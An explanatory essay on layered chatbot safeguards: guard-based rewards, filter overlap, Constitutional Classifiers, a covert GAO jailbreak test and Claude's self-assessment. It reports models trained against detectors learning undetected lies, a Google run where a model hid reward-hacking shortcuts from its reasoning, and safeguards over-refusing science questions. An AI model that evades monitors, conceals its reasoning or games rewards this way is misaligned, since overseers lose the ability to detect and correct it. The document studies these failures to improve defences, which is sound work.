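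In this example, using a continuous score as the reward makes nearly all the answers clearly safe, while using distance from the threshold leaves 60% of them blocked. The distance reward has a narrower range, but halving `β` to compensate would still leave about a quarter of the answers blocked. If a guard scores almost every text near 0 or 1, however, its continuous score will act much like a pass-or-block signal.

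The paper compares Boundary Guidance only with the untrained generators and those trained on helpfulness alone, not with either kind of block-avoiding training. Its experiments therefore can't show that block-avoiding training pushes answers towards the threshold, or that Boundary Guidance does better.

The Qwen team's safety reward was a pass-or-block signal. Its chatbot ended up refusing instead of writing borderline answers, because refusals passed easily. Once the hybrid reward penalised refusals, the judges began to disagree about more than a tenth of the answers. That would fit with the answers being close to the guard's threshold, but the team didn't publish the guard's scores for them, so they may not have been.

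### Learning to get past the detector

The main objection to training against any detector is that the generator may learn to evade it. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) makes this argument about AI agents that are rewarded for completing a task and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule brings a higher average reward even after the penalties, training can teach the agent to treat the rule as an obstacle to get around. Further training may then make it better at avoiding detection.

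In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this risk using lies instead of harmful content. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a true answer and a lie. In one example, an executive asks about problems with an app, and the lie conceals that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's activations to detect lies, then used it to help label pairs of answers for preference-tuning.

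The labels simulated people who prefer a lie unless the detector exposes it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1 point. For a lie chosen at random, the expected value is:

`2 × (1 − recall) − 1 × recall = 2 − 3 × recall`

The expected reward for a lie is above 1, the reward for telling the truth, only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. Yet when Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, it lied more than 85% of the time once the detector's recall fell below about 75%. At 70% recall, a random lie would have an expected reward of −0.1, so lying was rewarded more than telling the truth only because the model learned to write lies that the detector missed. A guard's average recall can therefore be a poor measure of its value for training, because the chatbot can learn to produce the kinds of output that the guard misses.

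Their results also support Ball and Haupt's premise for pass-or-block signals. After training with a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the model's answers were lies. The model had learned to tell lies that nearly always scored below the detector's threshold, though many still scored well above truthful answers.

Training against a detector didn't always teach the model to evade it. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the GRPO-trained model lied in only 8% of its answers. DPO kept the rate below 25% at realistic levels of recall, probably because the model learns from fixed pairs and can't try out new lies to see which ones pass. Raising `β`, which strengthens the `KL` penalty, also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, higher values brought the share of lies close to zero, whereas values below 0.05 led to roughly 90% undetected lies.

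These experiments rewarded undetected lies more than the truth, which a guard-based safety reward doesn't do by itself. But if a company adds a helpfulness reward, as the Qwen team did, a harmful answer that meets the user's request and gets past the guard might get a higher reward than a safe one. To prevent evasion, Cundy and Gleave recommend recall above 90%, which many guard models don't reach on chatbot responses.

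### Shortcuts that disappeared from the reasoning

Google observed a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without properly doing the task.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was small and not part of any released model. By the end of training, terms related to such shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions were 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about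 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the grader no longer received the reasoning, the model continued to discuss shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop discussing them in the other run. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This case applies only partly to a chatbot's answers. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it, but dangerous instructions have to appear in the answer, so removing the text a guard flags will often remove the harm too. The model can still learn to express the same harm in ways the guard misses.

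The warning applies more directly to the Qwen team's rewards, which require both the reasoning and the answer to be safe. This makes sense if users can read the reasoning, but it could also teach the chatbot to stop writing down intentions that a monitor is meant to detect. The team didn't test for this. Agents are even closer to Google's case, because they can do harm through their actions while their text looks harmless.

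The size of the effect may vary between models. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model with less control might be less able to keep its shortcuts out of its reasoning.

### Keeping a separate guard for deployment

A company can use one guard to train the generator and another to screen its answers. The generator then gets no reward for learning the second guard's weaknesses. Cundy and Gleave similarly recommend extra monitoring with a detector not used in training.

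How much a second guard helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each guard misses 15% of harmful answers, and training leaves only the harmful answers that the first one misses. If the guards' errors are independent, the second will catch 85% of these answers. If it shares two thirds of the first guard's errors, it will catch only a third. The Qwen team's results suggest that the overlap can be large. WildGuard, which had no role in the training, flagged at most 14% of the hybrid-trained chatbot's answers that Qwen3-235B classified as unsafe.

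A different type of detector may therefore be better than another guard trained on similar data. Anthropic found that a probe on the generator's activations and a separate guard complemented each other well. However, training the generator could change its activations, and the probe might then need retraining.

Using separate guards also conflicts with Boundary Guidance's aim of preparing the generator for the particular filter it will face. An answer far from one guard's threshold may be close to another's. Ball and Haupt leave the effect of switching guards to future work. A company also cannot safely save money by training with its weaker guard, because small guards greatly reduced helpfulness in Ball and Haupt's tests.

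If the company has only one guard, it can use a lower threshold for screening than for training. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, this would have caught many of the lies that scored just below the training threshold, but it would also have raised more false alarms. It would probably work less well after Boundary Guidance, because that method leaves few answers near the threshold.

Developers can also give the generator less opportunity to learn evasion during training by using DPO or a stronger KL penalty, but both limit how much it can improve. A more accurate guard makes fewer mistakes for the generator to exploit. Baum argues that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive to evade them, so developers would have to keep improving the monitors as generators become more capable.

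Whichever method a company uses, it should measure the guard's recall again on answers from the trained generator. Suppose training reduces harmful answers from 100 to 10 per 10,000, but the guard's recall on them falls from 85% to 40%. The number reaching users would still fall, from 15 to 6, but a company that assumed recall was still 85% would expect only one or two.

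## What filters and preference-tuning achieve together

Suppose a tuned generator gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests, and its guard model misses 16% of harmful answers in tests. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 200 get a harmful answer. If the guard also misses 16% of those 200, 32 reach the user, or 0.32% of the requests. If it misses 60% of them, 120 reach the user, or 1.2% of the requests.

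The lower figure assumes that the two models' errors are independent, so that the generator's remaining harmful answers are no harder to recognise than those in the guard's test set. They may well be harder. For example, someone might describe an elderly relative as confused and ask how to stop her from phoning her friends. The generator could mistake this for an ordinary question about care and answer it, and the guard could pass the answer for the same reason.

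*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether safety techniques fail in the same ways, includes a calculation in which several independent layers all fail together once in ten billion times. If the layers tended at all to fail on the same cases, they would all fail together far more often.

### How much filters overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that check the same text:

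`both miss = p_1 × p_2 + ρ × √(p_1 × (1 − p_1) × p_2 × (1 − p_2))`

Here `p_1` and `p_2` are the miss rates, and `ρ` is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. Two filters that each miss 10% together miss 1% if `ρ` is 0, 4.9% if it is 0.43, and 10% if it is 1.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this overlap on 560 dangerous actions by AI agents. He used a newer version of his AgentTrust rules and four general-purpose language models as judges. The table shows two of the pairs.

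| Pair | Separate miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The judge missed 7 of the 75 actions that the rules missed, or 9%, which is close to its usual miss rate. The other pair consisted of two judges, and each missed about half of the actions that the other missed.

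Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

`layers = log(share both miss) / log(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)`

For the two judges, this is log 0.052 / log 0.105, or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge, it is about 2.1, slightly better than two independent layers. All six pairs of judges overlapped significantly, including those from different companies. Rules that match the text of a command probably fail for different reasons than models that interpret it.

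A filter's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to other layers. Yang took each possible set of three judges, found the dangerous actions that all three missed, and counted how many of these another layer would stop. Across the four sets, the rules stopped 86 and a fourth judge stopped 22. If an action sent to a person for review counts as caught, the figures are much closer, at 31 and 21. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules stopped nothing that the three judges had missed.

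These results may make the rules look better than they are, because Yang's team used most of the test actions to tune or correct them. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions on a test set outside the field they were designed for. On another group's test set, where every layer missed most of the dangerous actions, the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between none and complete. The results also don't show why judges overlap. Some actions are hard for any judge to recognise, and Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap this explains range from 32% to 62%.

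Alotaibi and Ahmed found that difficulty has a large effect in chatbots too. They ran the same automated attack twice on Vicuna, an unprotected model, and the two runs tended to succeed on the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. They then attacked seven safeguards separately, and no pair had a correlation clearly above that level. Much of the apparent overlap between two safeguards' weaknesses may therefore come from requests that Vicuna answers easily.

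The researchers' safeguards also performed very differently against different attacks. A guard model with 8 billion parameters reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%, but another kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the effort. A linear probe that was good at telling ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones blocked none of the attack prompts. A company can't assume that an overlap measured on ordinary traffic will stay the same when someone is trying to get past the filters.

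### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Measuring a chatbot with and without its filters removes the need to estimate the overlap. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this for Anthropic's first pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses. The classifiers and the chatbot they protected were all versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic invited 405 outside testers to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of them actively took part and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

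The researchers then ran a random sample of the testers' prompts on versions of the system with different layers.

| System | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and the prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training, which for Claude includes preference-tuning, removed only about an eighth of the harmful answers. The prompt classifier removed about six sevenths of those that remained, and the response classifier removed three quarters of the rest. The starting rate of harmful answers was only 16%, probably because testers had changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards that even a model without safety training often gave little harmful detail.

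The classifiers in this test were too strict for a real product, since they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. With better training methods, the researchers got a lower attack success rate on the same prompts while refusing about 1.7% of traffic. But the testers had written those prompts to get past the earlier system, and nobody had yet tried to get past the new one, so the lower rate probably makes it look safer than it is.

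A second experiment used smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a policy on chemical weapons. The researchers tested them on 5,681 automatically generated attempts to get around safeguards that used methods absent from the classifiers' training data. The model with safety training gave harmful answers to 86% of these attempts. With the classifiers, the figure was below 5%.

The researchers first kept only the attempts that succeeded on a model without safety training. Those attempts would therefore succeed close to 100% of the time on that model, so safety training alone stopped roughly one in seven.

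These figures describe deliberate attempts at evasion, and safety training works much better against plain requests. In Mu and colleagues' tests on unsafe prompts from real chats, models trained on human safety labels produced almost no harmful outputs for a filter to catch.

One incident shows why companies should test the complete system as well as its parts. A tester seemed to have found a method that worked on every question, but a programming error was letting up to 128 more tokens through after the response classifier had flagged the text. Because the classifier had flagged the text correctly, measuring its recall would not have revealed the error.

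### Comparing all four combinations

The table for the first Constitutional Classifiers has no row for a model with classifiers but no safety training, so it can't show how much the training still contributed once the classifiers were in place. Measuring that requires testing four versions of a system: one with neither layer, one with only the filter, one with only the tuning, and one with both.

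We can roughly estimate all four from the Qwen team's results for its small chatbot. WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B both rated the chatbot's direct answers from before and after training with the hybrid reward. If we treat Qwen3-235B's ratings as correct, we can estimate what would have happened with WildGuard as the filter.

| | Harmful answers without a filter | Harmful answers that pass WildGuard |
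|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 52.5% | at least 17.2% |
| After this training | 13.5% | at least 11.6% |

The right-hand column subtracts the answers WildGuard flagged, on the assumption that all of them were harmful, which is the best case for the filter. If WildGuard had stopped the same share of harmful answers after training as in the first row, only 4.4% of the final answers would have been both harmful and unfiltered, instead of 11.6%.

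In this example, the tuned chatbot without a filter was safer than the untuned one with a filter, and adding the filter to the tuned chatbot helped only a little. The overlap between the effects of tuning and filtering may be unusually large because a guard model supplied the reward, and some of it may only reflect a stricter judge. The chatbot had already received general training, so the top row doesn't show a completely untuned model.

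A purpose-built experiment would need many harmful requests, because a tuned generator seldom fails. At the 2% rate in the opening example, 1,000 harmful requests would produce about 20 harmful answers. If the guard missed 12 of the 20, its true miss rate on such answers could be from about 36% to 81%. Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't measure the overlap precisely for Llama 2, which has stronger safety training than Vicuna, because their attack succeeded too rarely.

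### A covert test of four chatbots

Finished products have further safeguards, such as account suspension, and outsiders can test only the whole system. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Two produced plans for attacks meant to kill many people, and two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid.

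In each case the safeguards responded to GAO's prompts with refusals, removed text or suspended accounts, but GAO got around them with widely known methods. Every platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible. The information wasn't new, but GAO says putting it together would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

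This test shows that a determined person could get past all the layers of four leading products. It doesn't give a miss rate, because GAO chose the subjects and kept trying after the safeguards had reacted. If a system stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The tests of Anthropic's classifiers described above concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so good results there don't show how well a company's safeguards cover other kinds of attack.

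### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Repeated attempts also leave records that a company can examine later. Anthropic's self-assessment system, running since June 2026, adds a hidden instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

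Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's assessments with those of a stronger classifier. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those the classifier rated high priority. The researchers report that self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes two cases found through self-assessment. In one, a single business customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations related to child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children. In the other, a group was using Claude to automate a large investment and romance scam.

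ifeng also explains how the system uses the flags. Each night, it groups them by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to the safety team. Suppose an account has 20 conversations a day and the team reviews it if at least three are flagged. If false alarms are independent, a harmless account has about a 0.1% chance of review. An account with five harmful conversations has about a 93% chance, even if Claude catches only 78% of them. Real false alarms will cluster, because someone who tests software security for a living may trigger them all day. Anthropic can reduce this by listing permitted work in the hidden instruction.

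A model may not recognise harm it has just helped to produce. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate guard may understand less, but isn't exposed to whatever led the main model to cooperate. If a misleading prompt has led Claude to treat a request as legitimate, Claude may make the same mistake when it reviews the conversation.

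The 78% figure probably includes conversations in which Claude refused, and so had already recognised the problem, which means it doesn't settle the question. Suppose, hypothetically, that the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, of which Claude refused 700 and helped with 300. Self-assessment could reach 78% overall by catching 665 of the refused conversations (95%) and only 115 of the others (38%). Recall could therefore be high overall but much lower on the conversations that did the most harm. Anthropic could check this by reporting recall separately for requests that Claude refused and those it helped with.

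The comparison may also leave out some shared errors. According to ifeng, Claude learned to assess conversations by imitating a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and inherits that model's blind spots. If the stronger classifier in the comparison has the same blind spots, harmful conversations that both overlook don't count as misses.

There is good evidence that the assessments go beyond a learned list of bad topics. ifeng reports that when the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall in those areas hardly fell. Larger models also did much better, with recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rising from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Detecting some of the misuse that other methods missed may have required this kind of understanding.

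Self-assessment was much less effective at blocking attacks immediately. In tests described by ifeng, blocking flagged conversations reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. One reason is that blocking tells attackers which attempts have failed, so they can try a different approach. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment in the background, where it can't stop a harmful answer but can help the company find the account behind it. The 54% figure also fits O'Shei's concern, since an attacker who can mislead Claude into giving a harmful answer may also be able to mislead it when it assesses itself.

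Self-assessment is therefore more useful alongside separate guards than in place of them. It found misuse that the guards missed, so their misses differ at least partly, but Anthropic hasn't published how often both miss the same conversation.

### How false alarms add up

If nothing else changes, adding a filter that can block text on its own never lets more harmful text through, but it can block more harmless requests. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they wrongly block about 2%. When the filters block much of the same text, they catch less harm together, but they also wrongly block fewer harmless requests in total.

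A company can also choose to block text only when both filters flag it. The table assumes that each filter misses 10% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The correlation of 0.43 is about what Yang found between judges for missed actions, and the table applies it to both kinds of error.

| Text is blocked if | Misses, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
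|---|---|---|---|---|
| either filter flags it | 1.0% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| both filters flag it | 19.0% | 15.1% | 0.01% | 0.44% |

Blocking only what both filters flag nearly eliminates false alarms if their errors are independent, but almost doubles the misses. A cascade works this way, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* compares the cascade's first step to referring a request to a manager.

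Preference-tuning adds its own refusals to the filter's blocks. Suppose the generator declines 3% of harmless questions about medicines and the filter blocks 2%. Together they refuse between 3% and 5%, depending on how much the two groups of questions overlap. The total may be near 3% if the same alarming words trigger both.

Layers can also affect one another, which this arithmetic doesn't account for. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from separate tests that their seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but the combined system refused 83%. One likely reason is that some safeguards alter the prompt or add instructions to it, which changes what the other safeguards and the generator receive. The refusal rate is also high because such test prompts are often chosen to resemble harmful ones.

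The effect on ordinary users can be far smaller. When Sharma and colleagues tested their improved chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The average over all traffic is therefore a poor guide for a chemistry teacher, whose questions are much more likely to be blocked than requests for recipes.

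Claude Fable 5 shows how strong this concentration can be. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by deeplearning.ai, reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals by the safeguards counted as wrong answers. This suggests that the safeguards intervened on about two fifths of the questions.

Some of this was deliberate. Anthropic says it started with a very broad biology classifier, which it has since narrowed, because otherwise it would have had to delay the model's release by weeks or months.

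Sending a blocked request to a weaker model is less frustrating than refusing it, but it also lowers performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards sent to Claude Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the safeguards lowered performance.

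### Computing cost and delay

The improved pair of Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the chatbot alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite this increase and the extra refusals as reasons the first system was hard to deploy. Each separate layer adds its own computation, so two more guards of the same size would bring the increase to nearly half of what the chatbot uses.

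Layers that reuse the generator's calculations are much cheaper to run. Anthropic estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to running costs. A detector built into the generator with only one extra layer of computation did slightly better than a separate classifier at that price. But nobody had tried to evade that detector, and it might fail if someone did, as the probe did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests. Self-assessment reuses the calculations the system has already stored for the conversation, so it needs only a short instruction and about ten tokens of output. According to ifeng, this adds less than 2% to the computing cost.

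The delay depends on the order of the checks. Suppose a system's rules take 2 milliseconds, its guard model takes 70 and its large model takes 1,300.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1,372 ms | 1,372 ms |
| All at the same time | 1,300 ms | 1,300 ms |
| Large model checks only the 5% that the others flag | 137 ms | 1,372 ms |

Running the checks at the same time barely helps when one is much slower than the others. The last arrangement cuts the average wait by 90%, but one user in 20 still waits the full 1.4 seconds. Those users will include people with harmless questions about medicine, chemistry or computer security, who are also the most likely to have their requests blocked. A check that runs after the response, as self-assessment does, doesn't delay the answer, but the user will have read the answer by the time it is checked.
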